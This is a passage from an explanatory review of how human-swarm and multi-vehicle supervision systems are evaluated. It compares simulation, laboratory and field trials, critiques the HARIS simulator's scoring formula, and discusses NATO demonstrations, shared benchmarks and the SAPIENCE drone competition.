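Models are still useful for narrowing the choice of designs. Nehme compared 56 combinations of team size, task priority, search time and reaction time, simulating each 5,000 times. Running those 280,000 ten-minute missions with people would take more than five years of continuous testing. A sensible project would simulate many designs, then test the best few with people, along with at least one for which the model predicts little difference, in case the model omits something.

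### Simulators, laboratories and field exercises

A trial with people can use simulated or real robots. Trials in more realistic settings are usually harder to control and repeat.

| Setting | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots and simulated operator | What follows from the designers' assumptions in thousands of cases | Whether people behave as assumed |
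| People supervising simulated robots in a laboratory or online | Whether a change of design causes a change in human performance | Whether the effect survives real faults, delays and consequences |
| People supervising real robots in the field | Whether the system works there, and which unexpected faults occur | Which part caused the result, and how often rare faults happen |

*Demonstrating Performance Benefits of Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hunt, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) presents HARIS, the Human And Robot Interactive Swarm simulator, which is intended to make trials with people easier to run. It runs in a web browser, and several people can join the same mission. Researchers can place targets and hazards on a real map, change the interface or the robots' behaviour without restarting, and connect physical drones.

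In the example mission, five drones divide 12 possible casualties among themselves. As a drone approaches a target, its simulated image becomes clearer. The drone can fly all the way to find out whether the target is a casualty, or the user can classify the image earlier and save the rest of the journey. Users can compare their score with that of the same swarm working alone:

score = classifications per minute × proportion correct

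The comparison with an autonomous swarm is useful because it shows whether the person adds anything, but the score can reward guessing. If half of the targets are casualties, a careful user who classifies five images a minute with 95% accuracy scores 4.75, while one who guesses ten a minute with 50% accuracy scores 5. The formula also treats a missed casualty and a wasted journey as equally bad. A rescue service would need a different score, even if it used the same simulator. Hunt and colleagues report no results from users, so their demonstration shows that such a trial is possible but not how much people help.

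Laboratory trials let researchers repeat the same fault for every participant. Field trials are harder to repeat exactly because wind and radio interference differ from one run to the next, but they can reveal failures that nobody programmed into a simulator, as the OFFSET exercises did. Field trials are usually too short to measure how often rare failures occur. If 20 missions pass without the loss of a drone, the true rate of loss could still be as high as about one mission in seven.

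Some projects use both simulation and real robots. Jiang and colleagues trained their help-requesting software in simulated tunnels, then tested it on a real robot outdoors. Before the participants arrived, they ran the robot without human help to find where its autonomy failed. They did not build the outdoor course to match the simulation, although it had similar difficulties, such as narrow passages and dead ends. The benefit of the learned alerts therefore carried over to a different place and a real machine, but it may not carry over to trained operators, because most of the participants were novices.

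### What separate demonstrations can show

NATO's HFM-170 group on uninhabited vehicles brought together 15 technology demonstrations from eight countries, covering many human factors problems in supervising several vehicles. Each country could contribute at least one demonstration from its own research.

A collection like this can show that supervisory control is workable for different vehicles and missions, and reveal recurring problems. If operators in five countries all lose track of vehicles after an interruption, the cause probably goes beyond the design of any one screen.

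It is much weaker evidence for a general method of design. Suppose one country's operators succeed with plays and another's succeed with an improved timeline. The vehicles, tasks, training and measures of success also differ, so nobody can tell which interface is better or whether either would work in the other mission. Countries are also likely to choose their most promising projects, so 15 successes would not mean the methods usually succeed. To test a general method, several groups would have to apply it to different missions and compare it each time with a reasonable alternative.

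### Shared benchmarks and trained operators

A shared benchmark gives every research group the same task and scoring method. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2018), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, found no agreed set of metrics for these teams, mainly because their applications vary so much. Researchers also define the same terms differently. They have used "neglect tolerance" to mean the time a robot works without intervention, the time it spends idle, or a fall in its performance below expectations. Two groups could therefore correctly report different values for the same robot.

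*A Game Benchmark for Real-Time Human-Swarm Control* (Meyer, Pinosky and colleagues, 2022) offers a common task for rapidly changing situations. Two players command opposing swarms and capture robots by surrounding them. Captured robots change sides, so the size of each team can change quickly. Researchers can connect their own interface and control software to the open-source game. But each simulated robot is a moving point at its own altitude, so collisions never occur. The result also depends on the opponent, so two laboratories could compare scores only if they used the same opponent or played each other.

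Competitions provide a shared test with real machines. UK Defence Journal's *NATO tests autonomous drones without GPS* reports on the third SAPIENCE competition, in which four university teams from the UK, Austria, the United States and the Netherlands competed in the final round. The competition focuses on cooperation between autonomous aircraft, so it can compare the agents better than separate demonstrations can. However, a good result would not show that one operator could supervise them while doing another job.

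Trained operators are still uncommon in this research, even in the 2026 studies of teleoperation and robot alerts. A more informative benchmark would give trained operators a common mission and let each research group replace one part of the system at a time. Two planners, two interfaces and two training programmes, for example, would give eight combinations to test. The results would show whether a planner works well with one interface but badly with the other, which separate tests of the planner and the interface would miss.
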